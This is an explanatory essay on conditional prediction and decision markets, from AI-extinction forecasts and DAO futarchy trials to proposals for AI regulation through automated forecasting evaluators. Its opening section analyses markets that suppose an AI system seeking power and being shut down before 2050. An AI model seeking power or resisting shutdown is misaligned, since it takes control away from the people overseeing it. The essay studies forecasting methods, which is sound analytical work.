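In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues opened a series on Metaculus with one question on extinction, four on possible warning signs, and four conditional pairs linking the warning signs to extinction. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* uses the same material. In May 2026, with only two traders, it showed a 45% chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100 if people shut down an AI system before 2050 because it was seeking power, and a 13% chance if they did not.

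If the gap were a causal effect, shutting down a power-seeking AI would raise the risk of near-extinction by 32 percentage points. The obvious alternative is that people only shut down such a system in worlds where one exists. Another Manifold market, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?*, put the chance of a shutdown at 66% in May 2025, with eight traders. These invented figures for 1,000 possible futures fit all three prices:

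| | Futures | Near-extinctions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI seeks power and people shut it down | 660 | 297 | 45% |
| An AI seeks power and nobody shuts it down | 60 | 44 | 73% |
| No AI seeks power | 280 | 0 | 0% |

The remaining 340 futures have no shutdown, and 44 of them end in near-extinction, which gives the 13%. But where an AI seeks power, the risk is much lower if people shut it down. So a shutdown is a good idea in this version, although the pair makes it look disastrous.

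A better pair of questions would both be conditional on an independent evaluator having caught an AI system seeking power. One would add the condition that the developer shut the system down within 30 days, and the other that the developer kept it running. Using the figures in the table, the prices would be 45% and 73%, respectively, if a shutdown were unrelated to how dangerous the system was. Some confounding would probably remain, because a system that people can shut down may be weaker than one they can't.

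The 30-day limit would also fix a timing problem. Under the existing wording, if AI killed nearly everyone in 2035 before anyone had shut down such a system, that future would probably fall in the no-shutdown branch because the deaths would have prevented a shutdown. A short deadline, with an outcome that counted only later deaths, would rule this out.

### Do the branches add up?

The two branches of a pair should average to the ordinary probability of the outcome, with each weighted by the chance of its condition:

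P(O) = P(A) × P(O | A) + P(not A) × P(O | not A).

For the shutdown pair this gives

0.66 × 45% + 0.34 × 13% = 34%.

The same Manifold market had another pair of estimates for the same outcome. It gave a 13% chance of near-extinction if revenue from deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, doubled every two years between 2023 and 2030, and 5% if it didn't. The overall chance is a weighted average of these two, so it must lie between 5% and 13% and can't be 34%. A newer estimate of the chance of a shutdown wouldn't resolve the conflict, because the shutdown pair always implies an overall chance between 13% and 45%. The two pairs are consistent only if the overall chance is exactly 13%, which would mean that a shutdown was impossible and the growth in revenue was certain.

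A trader could exploit this without any opinion about AI. She would buy 100 shares in near-extinction in each revenue branch and bet against 100 in each shutdown branch. Manifold would refund one bet from each pair, and the other two would leave her with this profit in mana, whether or not the disaster happened:

| | Revenue doubles every two years | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 45 − 13 = 32 | 45 − 5 = 40 |
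| No shutdown | 13 − 13 = 0 | 13 − 5 = 8 |

In theory she can't lose, but she would have to stake 160 mana, might wait until 2100 to get some of it back, and would move the prices against herself in such a small market.

The user lbiii (2024) posted an unconditional question about the same outcome on Metaculus. In October 2025, the median forecast among 76 forecasters was 2%, lower than every branch of both Manifold pairs. The two sites have different forecasters, so the gap doesn't show that either group contradicts itself.

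An older set of Metaculus questions allows a check within one site, although the figures come from different months. In August 2025 the community gave a 35% chance to a global catastrophe by 2100, in a question by the user Tamay (2018). If one occurred, forecasters gave a 27% chance that AI would be responsible. In June 2026, 329 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by at least 95%. Multiplying these gives

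0.35 × 0.27 × 0.30 = 2.8%.

A 95% fall would leave about 400 million people, far more than 5,000. The 2% and 2.8% figures are therefore consistent only if about seven in ten of these disasters left fewer than 5,000 survivors. According to a comment on the forum post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, related Metaculus forecasts can be fairly inconsistent because different users answer each question.

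Conditional forecasts can also change a lot over time. The 30% in this calculation was 45% in December 2024, when that question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) had 241 forecasters and a range of 13% to 86% around the median. Using 45% would make the product 4.3%. In Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), the forecast chance of an insufficient policy response rose from 69% in February 2025 to 80% by October, while the number of forecasters grew from 22 to 34.

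### Betting on tomorrow's conditional price

Alexander's January post also proposes a way to remove confounders that become public before a decision. An exchange opens an ordinary pair of conditional markets, then a second pair in which each market pays the price of its counterpart in the first pair on the day before the decision. This may be the solution to selection bias that Hanson mentioned in his January note.

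In his example, there is a 25% chance that the country strikes oil before an election. Oil would raise economic growth under either party and lift the Republicans' chance of winning from 50% to 90%. Growth would be 3 points higher under the Democrats whether or not the country strikes oil.

| | Democrats win | Republicans win | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional markets today | 5.3% | 3.9% | 1.4 points |
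| Markets on the election-eve prices | 6.25% | 3.25% | 3 points |

The second pair gives the right answer because both election-eve prices exist no matter who wins. The exchange refunds no trades, and traders can weight the oil scenario by its ordinary 25% chance.

The same method would correct the earlier example, in which a pause appeared to double the risk, if everyone learned before the vote whether the world was dangerous. The second pair would then trade at the causal figures, 11.8 and 15.5 cents. If only the legislators learned it, the first pair would still trade at 22.7 and 10.6 cents on the eve of the vote, and the second pair would have the same error. Alexander accepts that hidden facts could still bias the result, but calls his own example of one a stretch. Such hidden facts are more plausible for AI, because laboratories keep many test results private. A trader who held contracts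 in the second pair could also profit by pushing the first pair's prices on the final day, especially if few people were trading.

### Reading an effect from a price change

An ordinary market can sometimes show the effect of a decision without a conditional pair. Hanania judges Argentine president Javier Milei's policies by how financial markets react when his political prospects improve or worsen. In March 2026 Astral Codex Ten applied similar reasoning to the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". On Polymarket, the chance that Anthropic would reach a valuation of $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%.

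The 14-point fall understates the expected effect if traders had seen the decision coming. Suppose they had already given it a 30% chance. Then the 90% was an average of 76% with the label and an unknown x without it:

0.3 × 76% + 0.7 × x = 90%, which gives x = 96%.

The expected effect would be 20 points instead of 14. The label could still have been harmful despite the later recovery. Alexander thinks the recovery happened partly because Anthropic seemed likely to win on appeal. If so, traders were pricing a label that might not last.

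Other news in the same few days can distort the estimate, and the method only works after something has changed how likely the decision is. It also needs an outcome that people already trade heavily. Anthropic's valuation is one, but it measures what the label cost investors, not whether the label made AI accidents less likely.

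## What happened where conditional markets guided real decisions?

Political parties were among the first organisations that could have used conditional prices. Before the 1996 American presidential election, the Iowa Electronic Markets let people bet on how various Republicans would do against Bill Clinton if the party nominated them. The economists Joyce Berg and Thomas Rietz later argued that Republicans could have learned from these prices that Bob Dole, their eventual nominee, was a weak candidate.

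The prices may have made Dole look weaker than he was relative to the other Republicans, though. As the front runner, he would win the nomination in most circumstances, while a long shot would win mainly if voters turned out to like him much more than expected. Traders had to price a long shot's chances against Clinton on that assumption. The election showed that Dole lost, but not whether another Republican would have done better, because Clinton never faced the others. The Iowa markets offered similar contracts on the Democratic contenders in 2004, with the same weakness.

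### The expected cost of the Iraq war

Before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, an online exchange sold a contract that paid $100 if Saddam Hussein lost power by June. *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?* (Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2003) ran several tests and concluded that the contract's price was a plausible estimate of the probability of war. This made it possible to compare changes in that probability with changes in oil and share prices. *Using Markets to Inform Policy* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2009) reports that when the probability rose by 10 percentage points, oil rose by $1 a barrel and the S&P 500 index of American shares fell by 1.5%.

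Write π for the probability of war, W for the level of the index that investors expect with a war, and N for the level they expect without one. Then

index = πW + (1 − π)N,

so an extra 10 points of probability moves the index by a tenth of W − N. A fall of 1.5% therefore implies that investors expected war to reduce share prices by about 15%. By the same calculation, they expected it to add about $10 to the price of a barrel of oil, though futures prices suggested that this would wear off within about a year and a half. Prices of share options also implied a substantial chance of an extremely bad outcome.

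The calculation assumes that news about the war changes π but not W or N. Suppose inspectors had found hidden weapons, which raised the chance of war by 10 percentage points, and shares had fallen by 1.5%. If a third of that fall came from fear of the weapons themselves, the expected cost of the war would be 10%, not 15%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz have some evidence that investors were reacting mainly to the war. War news explained a large part of the daily movements in oil and share prices, and the pattern held in data from after their first analysis. When the war began better than investors had feared, the industries and countries that had suffered most from war news recovered. But even a perfect estimate wouldn't show whether the invasion was a good decision, because nobody observed 2003 without it and share prices leave out most of the harm a war does.

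*Pricing Political Risks with Prediction Markets* uses the fall in share prices to argue that such markets can guide decisions. The abstract of *Prediction Markets*, a general survey by Wolfers and Zitzewitz, is more cautious. It says that conditional markets can show how traders expect two things to move together, but leave "the usual problem of disentangling correlation from causation".

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, wanted to use conditional markets routinely. According to Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), its Policy Analysis Market might have offered contracts on how fast Egypt's non-oil economy would grow, or on whether American troops would leave a given country within two years. Traders could also have bet on combinations, such as a country's growth if the troops left. The price of that bet would have been a confounded measure of the withdrawal's effect, because armies tend to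 leave places that have become calmer. The press reported on the market in July 2003, and senators accused the Pentagon of inviting people to bet on terrorism. The Pentagon cancelled it within days, before it had opened, so nobody found out how well it would have worked.

### Optimism's grants contest

Organisations built on blockchains have since let market prices determine their decisions. Many are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), in which holders of a digital token vote on proposals and software carries out the results. They can commit to acting on a market price more easily than a legislature can, because the software can pay out a grant without further approval.

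In 2025 Optimism, which runs a blockchain network, held a contest between a market and its usual committee, the Grants Council. It invited 23 projects to compete, although its final analysis covers 22. The market and the council each chose five to receive 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens, with the aim of increasing deposits on the Superchain, a group of blockchains that includes Optimism's own. Forecasters in the market estimated how much each project's deposits would grow in the 84 days from 20 March if it received a grant, and the market chose the five projects with the highest forecasts.

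Forecasters traded with play money, but the best could win real OP tokens. New participants received 50 play tokens, and people with a record of work for Optimism received more. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* (2025) reports 430 forecasters and 5,898 trades, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bot accounts. Nearly nine in ten forecasters were new to Optimism's governance.

| Market's rank | Project | Forecast growth with a grant | Council's rank | Who funded it |
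|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rocket Pool | $59 million | 2 | Market |
| 2 | SuperForm | $48 million | 3 | Market |
| 3 | Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 6 | Market |
| 4 | Avantis | $44 million | Below 10 | Market |
| 5 | Polynomial | $41.2 million | Below 10 | Market |
| 6 | Silo | $41.2 million | 8 | Council |
| 7 | Extra Finance | $39.7 million | 1 | Council |
| 8 | Reservoir | $38.8 million | 5 | Council |
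| 9 | Sushiswap | $37.7 million | Below 10 | Nobody |
| 10 | Gyroscope | $37.4 million | 4 | Council |

No project could receive two grants, so the council's money for Rocket Pool, SuperForm and Balancer & Beets went to projects further down its list. One of these was QiDAO, which is not in the market's top ten.

The market's forecasts were far too high. They put the total gain in deposits for its five winners at about $239 million, while a commenter on Optimism's findings put the actual gain at about $31 million. Rocket Pool, the favourite, gained nothing. People had apparently confused deposits in Rocket Pool itself with the use of its token on other platforms, which didn't count. The council made the same mistake and ranked Rocket Pool second.

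Optimism suggests several causes. Forecasters had no money to lose, and some may have traded to help particular projects win grants rather than to forecast accurately. Every market also opened at $50 million, and the ten highest forecasts stayed fairly close to that figure. In the forum thread *Experimenting with Futarchy for Optimism Grant Allocation Decisions*, one participant pointed out that forecasters had a separate allowance for each project, so they didn't have to save their tokens for the forecasts they thought were most wrong, as they would with their own money. The same participant, who had started with 100 play tokens, noticed that he could change the top five by swapping his holdings in one market. Polynomial took the last of the five places with a forecast of $41.2 million, about $36,000 more than Silo's.

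### Did the market choose better than the council?

A market's forecasts can be wrong about amounts and still rank the options well. Optimism found that the market's top five projects gained about $32.5 million more in total than the council's top five. The market's five included the two projects that grew most, but also the worst performer of all the projects either side chose.

The comparison had one strength, because the council's favourites also received grants. Usually nobody learns how the rejected options would have done with the money. But both lists included Rocket Pool and SuperForm, so the result depends on the other three projects on each list. If both sides had picked those three at random, the market would still have come out ahead half the time. Most of the market's lead came from Balancer & Beets, which missed the top five on the council's scoring scale by one point.

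In a reply to the findings, written from the council's side, the council was described as a poor control group because its members normally study detailed applications and negotiate with the teams, but this time had little more than names on a spreadsheet. Some left voting slots blank. The suggested alternative was to compare the market with a random selection. Optimism answered that the council had been free to run its usual process, and that the difference in information was part of what the contest was meant to compare.

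The reply also asked for the results in euros and ether, Ethereum's main currency, because a rise in the price of deposited assets looks like growth even if nobody makes a new deposit. During the contest, a participant complained that the falling price of OP tokens was disturbing the experiment. The grants were in OP, so their value fell too. A shared price movement doesn't by itself favour either side, but it could if their projects held different assets.

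### Growth with a grant or growth because of it?

Even if the market had clearly beaten the council at finding projects that grew, it would not have shown that its grants did more good. Optimism ranked projects by how much they would grow with a grant, whatever they would have done without one. In this invented example, that rule picks the wrong project:

| | Growth without a grant | Growth with a grant | Effect of the grant |
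|---|---|---|---|
| Project X | $30 million | $31 million | $1 million |
| Project Y | $2 million | $12 million | $10 million |

The contest would have funded X, even though a grant to Y would achieve ten times as much. A participant in *Futarchy experiment*, another discussion on Optimism's forum, worried that the contest seemed only to support whatever people expected to do well, when it was also influencing what would do well.

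Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* estimates the effect of the market's grants using regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it. Polynomial won the market's last grant with a forecast almost the same as Silo's, so the choice between them was close to chance. If Polynomial then grew faster, the grant might be the reason. Using 8,514 daily records, the analysis first found that grants increased deposits. After it adjusted for each project's growth since December 2024, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant.

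The daily records come from only 22 projects, so they make the estimate look more precise than it can be. More seriously, the analysis counts 17 projects as having received no grant, but Optimism's own table shows that five of them, including Silo, received council grants of the same size. Four of the five projects just below the market's cut-off received council grants, so comparing projects just above and below the cut-off would show little difference even if grants worked very well. Optimism mentions spillovers between treated and untreated projects among its reasons for caution.

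That July, the Uniswap Foundation, which supports the Uniswap trading exchange, asked the better question of how much a $100,000 grant would increase deposits at each of four competing lending platforms. Traders used real money to price each platform's future deposits on the foundation's blockchain, once with the grant and once without it. The platform with the largest gap between the two prices would win, so the rule would have chosen project Y. Geer (2025), writing for the foundation, reports that 29 traders traded more than $70,000 in five days and that the grant went to Morpho.

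Over the following month Morpho's deposits averaged $207 million, 11.8% more than expected. Geer treats the result as a proof of concept, and it does show that a small group of traders could run such a market to the end, but it doesn't show that the grant caused the growth. The market had priced each of the four platforms with and without a grant. Only Morpho's price with a grant and the other three platforms' prices without one could be checked against actual deposits, so nobody knows whether Morpho really had the largest gap between deposits with and without a grant.

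The trial was also expensive for its size. The Uniswap Foundation set aside another $100,000 to attract traders and liquidity to this market and a second one (*Lending Protocol Growth Grant distributed via CFMs*). The second market was to award two grants of $400,000 in August (*Conditional Funding Markets launch for Unichain lending protocols*). Geer lists complexity and bias from insiders among the problems to solve in future versions.

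### MetaDAO

MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain, uses markets for its major decisions. It practises asset futarchy, in which each proposal has a pass market and a fail market for the META token. Under the usual rule, described in Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*, a proposal passes if the time-weighted average price is at least 3% higher in the pass market than in the fail market. The software then carries out proposals that pass.

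The average makes a last-minute push expensive. Suppose META trades at $100 in both markets for the first four days of a five-day vote. To raise the pass market's average to $103, a manipulator has to hold the price at $115 for the whole of the last day. (The drawback, as with the week-long average in the licensing rule, is that news can arrive while the averaging is under way.)

Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* says the decisions have ranged from building new products to destroying 99% of the treasury, and that a proposal to release a product called Futard.io attracted record trading. According to Bankless' *The Beauty of Futarchy*, traders once voted to destroy tokens against the wishes of MetaDAO's team, which is a good sign that the markets' decisions are binding.

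The best-known attempt to force a result came from a trader named Ben Hawkins, who proposed to buy $50,000 worth of META below the market price. MetaDAO's founder, known as Prophet, says in an interview summarised in Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* that Hawkins spent $250,000 trying to pass the proposal, much of it on tokens in the pass market. Other traders responded and the proposal failed. Prophet cites this as evidence that the system resists manipulation.

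This case is weaker evidence than the $250,000 suggests. Since the proposal failed, Hawkins should have got back whatever he spent in the pass market, so his attempt may have cost him little. The case does show that other people were willing to sell to him at inflated prices. In a thinner market, or with a prize much larger than a discount on $50,000 of tokens, too few people might have been willing to sell. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* also describes attacks that are subtler than a simple purchase.

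*DAOs of Collective Intelligence?* (2024), an academic case study, concludes that MetaDAO largely meets its criteria for a viable DAO, and particularly praises the use of markets in place of votes. The criteria cover how an organisation works, such as whether its members discuss proposals, but not whether its decisions turn out well. According to the study, MetaDAO also appointed "benevolent dictators" who could act without waiting for a proposal to pass, apparently because even an organisation devoted to futarchy found it too slow for everyday management.

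It is hard to tell from META's later price whether MetaDAO's decisions were good. Suppose a proposal passes with META at $110 in the pass market and $100 in the fail market, and a month later the token trades at $90. The proposal may have been a mistake, or the whole market for digital tokens may have fallen and META would have been at $80 without the proposal. The $100 price can't show which is true, because the software cancelled the fail-market trades when the proposal passed.

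Some decisions, such as whether to close a fund, are easier to judge. Bankless mentions mtnCapital, a fund that grew out of MetaDAO, whose traders voted to close it and return its money to token holders after it lost momentum. If such a fund holds $1 for each token and the tokens trade at 70 cents, holders can work out what closure is worth without a forecast. The pass price will be close to $1, and holders gain unless the fund would have recovered. Holders have the least need for a market in cases like this, where it is most trustworthy.

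### Trials with a random choice

A trial can test a market's choices more directly if it also tries some options at random. The software company Kleros ran such a trial in 2026 with 16 films. Traders using real money predicted what rating its technology chief, Clément Lesaege, would give each film if he watched it. He then watched the three films with the highest prices, one chosen at random, and one he chose himself. *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026) gives the results, where a rating of 76 means he liked the film more than 76% of those he had rated.

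| Film | Who chose it | Market's forecast | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Angry Men | Market | 71 | 27 |
| Alien | Market | 70 | 23 |
| Bacurau | Market | 67 | 30 |
| Judge Dredd | Random number | 54 | 37 |
| Demolition Man | Lesaege | 61 | 76 |

The market's three choices averaged 27, and Lesaege preferred the random film to all three. One random film is very weak evidence, but without it Kleros could have compared the market's choices only with Lesaege's own choice. The market overestimated its choices by an average of 43 points and the random film by 17. A larger overestimate for the chosen films is expected when a market picks the highest of many uncertain forecasts.

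The market's average error was 32 points, compared with 38 for the average ratings on Criticker, a film site. Kleros calls this "a real signal, not noise", which is too confident for a sample of five films, and the market ranked the films no better than Criticker did. Lesaege's own ChatGPT account, which had a record of his tastes, had an average error of only 19 points.

Kleros blames part of the error on the way Lesaege records ratings. He is more likely to rate films he liked, so a film could rank low on his list and still be better than most films he has seen. He also tends to watch films he expects to enjoy, so traders may have forecast his ratings as if he had chosen the films himself, rather than having them chosen for him. For the next round he selected the candidates himself, which should make the forecasts more accurate but also means that traders no longer have to pick out good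 films from bad ones.

In the most careful trial, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues used a market to decide which of 41 published experiments to repeat (*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*). They gave researchers $50 each to trade on whether each result would hold up, and 162 of them made 4,412 trades. The rule was to repeat the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two of the remaining 17 at random. Each of those 17 had a 2/17 chance of being repeated, or about 12%, and payoffs on it were 8.5 times as large. The trial used the method of Chen and colleagues, and Chen was on the team.

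Ten of the 12 experiments with the highest prices replicated, compared with four of the 12 with the lowest. Both randomly chosen experiments failed to replicate. The correlation between prices and results was 0.51. Holzmeister and colleagues call this "suggestive evidence" because they had set a stricter standard than usual.

The researchers repeated experiments from both ends of the list, so they could see what a decision maker would have given up. Suppose a funder wanted to find unreliable results and could afford 12 replications. Eight of the 12 lowest-priced experiments failed to replicate. Across all 26 repeated experiments, the failure rate was 46%. If the untested experiments were similar, 12 random picks would have found between five and six failures on average. The market therefore seems to have improved the choice, though a difference of two or three failures could be luck.

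A survey could have provided much of that improvement without a market. Before trading began, the same researchers answered a survey about each experiment, and their average answers correlated at 0.90 with the final prices. The average error was 35 points for the market and 42 for the survey. On the Brier score, which is the average squared error, so lower is better, the market scored 0.188 and the survey 0.202, a difference that was not statistically significant. Giving every experiment a 54% chance, the actual success rate, would have scored 0.249. A funder could have used the survey to pick much the same experiments without needing payoffs 8.5 times as large.

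These forecasts also avoid the hardest part of evaluating a policy, which is that a grant or a law changes the outcome traders are forecasting. Repeating an experiment only reveals whether its original result was sound.

### How could a trial show that decisions improved?

Some researchers have tried to estimate the missing outcome themselves. In *Futarchy in decentralized science*, Weidener and Shilina took past proposals from VitaDAO, which funds research on ageing, and asked whether a market would have made the same decisions. They ran no markets. For each proposal, they used the actual result as the value of passing it and their own conservative estimate of the status quo as the value of rejecting it. They report complete agreement, but under this method a project that raised $4 million will always be valued above a status quo estimated at zero. They also knew how the members had voted,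 and they warn that the exercise is not a test of real markets.

Another approach is to test the market on a decision whose right answer everyone knows. *Request for participation in Futarchy experiments*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, describes an imaginary company choosing between two chief executives. The contracts use the future difficulty of mining a digital currency as a stand-in for revenue. Those for executive B pay according to that difficulty, and those for executive A pay the same amount plus a fixed sum, x. Nobody knows what the difficulty will be, but the price for A should always be exactly x higher. The organisers would offer a reward to anyone who could push the gap below x. Such a trial can show whether traders keep the gap at x when someone is paid to shrink it, but not whether they know anything about real executives, because they are told which one is better.

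An organisation could test whether markets choose better than committees by having a market and a committee rank the same candidates, then drawing lots whenever they disagree about which of two to fund. Each draw would give one fair comparison, provided that the organisation tracked both candidates and gave no other money to the one that lost the draw. If the market's candidate did better in 60% of cases, the organisation would need nearly 200 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Optimism's contest had only three projects on each side. A large research funder might reach 200 comparisons within a few years, and an AI laboratory could do so sooner by testing small changes to its safeguards. The method would not work for licensing laws for frontier models, because no government will pass 200 of them.

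## What decision markets have been proposed for AI governance?

Nobody seems to have published a complete design for a decision market on an AI law, a training pause or the release of a model. The closest to a working example is Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025), a start-up's plan to use play-money markets to choose research projects for a training programme. The most detailed proposal for regulation, Abaluck's *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), involves no trading. AI systems inside the laboratories would forecast disasters, and a high forecast would trigger a pause. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* (2026) describes automated forecasts for individual decision makers, such as donors. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, a short forum post, suggests subsidising markets to inform the public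 about what is happening inside laboratories.

| Proposal | Condition | Outcome | Who forecasts | Link to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geodesic | Geodesic selects a project | Five signs of success, such as a published paper | Anyone on Manifold | The highest average price wins |
| Abaluck | A laboratory carries on with its plans | A specified disaster within 1, 3, 6 or 12 months | Several AI systems with inside access | A pause above a set risk |
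| FutureSearch | A donor gives nothing, part or all of a grant | An outside body uses the work | One AI system | Advice to the donor |
| Transparency markets | None stated | Events inside laboratories | The public and insiders | None stated |

Only Geodesic's plan is a decision market. Abaluck and FutureSearch use conditional forecasts, without any trading.

No AI regulator or safety institute appears to have a plan to run itself by futarchy. The Tony Blair Institute's *A Prediction (Worth Testing)* (2022) describes a general design for government, using the example of a school board that opens a market on each of three literacy programmes and commits to the one with the highest price. If every price is below 20 cents, the board can cancel all the bets and look for better programmes. An AI regulator could copy the procedure, but the paper doesn't discuss AI.

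### Choosing research projects

Geodesic wrote nine proposals in three groups and planned to choose one from each group. Manifold users bet on five outcomes for each proposal. Two were about upvotes for a post on the forum LessWrong, and the other three were about whether the project would produce a paper, whether a leading conference would accept it, and whether it would receive ten citations.

Some of these outcomes were conditional. If a project produced no paper, for example, the exchange would cancel the bets on whether a conference accepted it. Averaging the forecasts can therefore favour projects that are unlikely to produce a paper. Suppose one project has a 60% chance of producing a paper, which would then have a 60% chance of acceptance. Another has a 30% chance of producing a paper, which would then have a 95% chance of acceptance. The second has the higher average on those two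 questions (62.5% against 60%), but it is less likely to end with an accepted paper (28.5% against 36%).

A reader asked whether Geodesic would randomise some of its choices. Geodesic declined, saying that the options were similar, the market made the decision and the projects' mentors were trading. Letting mentors trade helps with hidden information, but it also lets a mentor push up the price of the project he most wants to run, and he risks little by doing so because the market uses play money. Geodesic does not appear to have published any results, and the last citation counts may not be due until September 2027.

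### Abaluck's automated evaluators

Many safety policies require new safeguards once a model has shown a dangerous capability. The economist Jason Abaluck objects that tested capabilities may be poor signs of danger, or may appear only after a dangerous change that nobody was measuring. He proposes that a government agency or its contractor build several forecasting systems on top of frontier models. These systems would have read-only access to every frontier laboratory's code, training runs and research notes.

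Each evaluator would separately forecast the chance of particular disasters if the laboratory continued as planned. A rule fixed in advance would combine the forecasts into one figure. If that figure crossed a threshold, the regulator would pause frontier development and send in human auditors. Development could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

Abaluck wants every forecast to be as precise as a contract on Kalshi or Polymarket, and gives five parts that it must specify:

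| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI offers general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Place and population | People anywhere in the world |
| Causal role of the model | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or GPT-7 contributed substantially |

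The fifth part is the hardest to settle. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* rules out contracts that depend on what AI "caused", because nobody can observe causation. Investigators might find that an attacker had used GPT-7, but they would have to guess whether he could have carried out the attack without it.

The fifth part also changes what the forecast measures. If OpenAI never releases GPT-7, hardly any disaster can count, so the forecast measures the harm done with GPT-7, not the harm that withholding it would prevent. For example, if attackers could turn to a competitor's model, the total risk of a biological disaster might be 4% with the release and 3.5% without it, so stopping the release would lower the risk by only half a percentage point. Abaluck accepts that forecasts of a regulation's effects are more useful in principle. But they depend heavily on the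 regulation's details, so he settles for forecasts that show "that some action is needed" without showing which one.

The conditions need careful wording too. In the earlier release example, a model had a 20% chance of a serious fault, and releasing it untested carried a 7.6% risk of an incident. Suppose an evaluator forecasts the risk of an incident if the laboratory releases the model in three months. It knows that the evaluators will have found any fault by then and that the regulator will block a faulty model, so it answers 2%. The same problem can arise during a pause, because a forecast "given resumption" assumes that the regulator has seen reason to allow it. Asking for the risk if the laboratory went ahead today, regardless of what the evaluators had found, would avoid this.

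Abaluck suggests that the headline figure could be the largest of the separate risks. With a threshold of 4%, five independent risks of 3% each would not trigger a pause, even though the chance of at least one disaster would be 14%. He leaves the choice of threshold to later work and says only that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action.

Before any of this took effect, the evaluators would have to show that they forecast well compared with humans. Abaluck would first test whether inside access helps them predict frequent events, such as release dates and benchmark results, and then test them on precursors of disaster. For example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview made training a small neural network about 52 times faster, compared with four times for a skilled human. Evaluators could try to predict the next such figure. Until the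 evaluators matched superforecasters, the regulator would also consult superforecasters, though less often.

These tests would show whether an evaluator understands the laboratory, but they would be less useful for judging the evaluator's forecasts of rare disasters. Even if a risk were far below 1%, a regulator would need about 300 independent cases without a disaster to reject the hypothesis that it was 1%.

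### How good are automated forecasters?

Abaluck found in June 2026 that the best language models were about as accurate as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters. But in July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test.

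The superforecasters in that comparison made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, and the institute planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many of the questions concern weather, sport or finance, where access to data matters more than judgement. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. ForecastBench also takes some questions from prediction sites and gives the forecasters the current price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by August none of the forecasters had reliably beaten that price. Someone evaluating a secret model would have no market price to start from.

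Metaculus has humans and machines answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a gap easily explained by chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a regulator would do better to average a few good evaluators than every available system.

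These scores are for ordinary questions about what will happen, but conditional and causal questions matter more here. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from late 2026, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse on them. Its experts think the systems have improved but still trail top superforecasters, and they expect a better measurement within months. There are no studies of causal forecasts.

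The institute has found a way to test an AI system's forecasts of a decision's effects using Freeciv, a strategy game in which a researcher can reload a saved position, change a single decision and play on. Repeating this many times gives the decision's true effect, which the researcher can compare with the forecast. Poor forecasts in the game would be a clear warning against relying on the system to forecast the effects of AI laws, though good ones wouldn't prove that it could.

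*The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that leading human and automated forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. An evaluator watching for recursive self-improvement could easily make the same mistake.

### Asking for the effect directly

FutureSearch asked Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, for the chance that AI would cause more than $1 billion of damage if the United States paused frontier training by law before the end of 2026, and the chance if it did not. Opus 5 estimated 62% with a pause and 8% without. It gave the pause itself a 1.5% chance and reasoned that only a severe shock could bring it about. Abaluck's evaluators could make the same inference about any condition that depends on what a government does.

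FutureSearch tries to remedy this by telling its forecaster to imagine advising someone who will decide soon, and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical in which other people react realistically. FutureSearch says this works only when one person decides, supplies the relevant facts, acts soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A legislature doesn't meet the first condition, and the company says it has not fixed its own pause example. It has a published track record for ordinary forecasts, but for forecasts of this kind it relies on its impression that the reasoning looks like a good human adviser's.

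*using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a 2026 post by a FutureSearch employee, applies conditional forecasts to 18 AI safety groups seeking funding. For the campaign group ControlAI, the forecast chance of getting 250 parliamentarians to back its statements rose from 39% with no donation to 70% with $1 million. For AI Safety Camp, a $50,000 donation raised the forecast chance that recognised safety groups would adopt two of its outputs from 16% to 26%. ControlAI's 31-point gain is the largest of the 18, but it amounts to about 3 points per $100,000, compared with 20 for AI Safety Camp. Because the outcomes differ in difficulty and value, a donor cannot tell from either the total gain or the gain per dollar where money would do the most good.

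Governments have begun to buy automated forecasts of other kinds. The forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with regulatory scenarios for its industry, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

### Automated traders and markets inside laboratories

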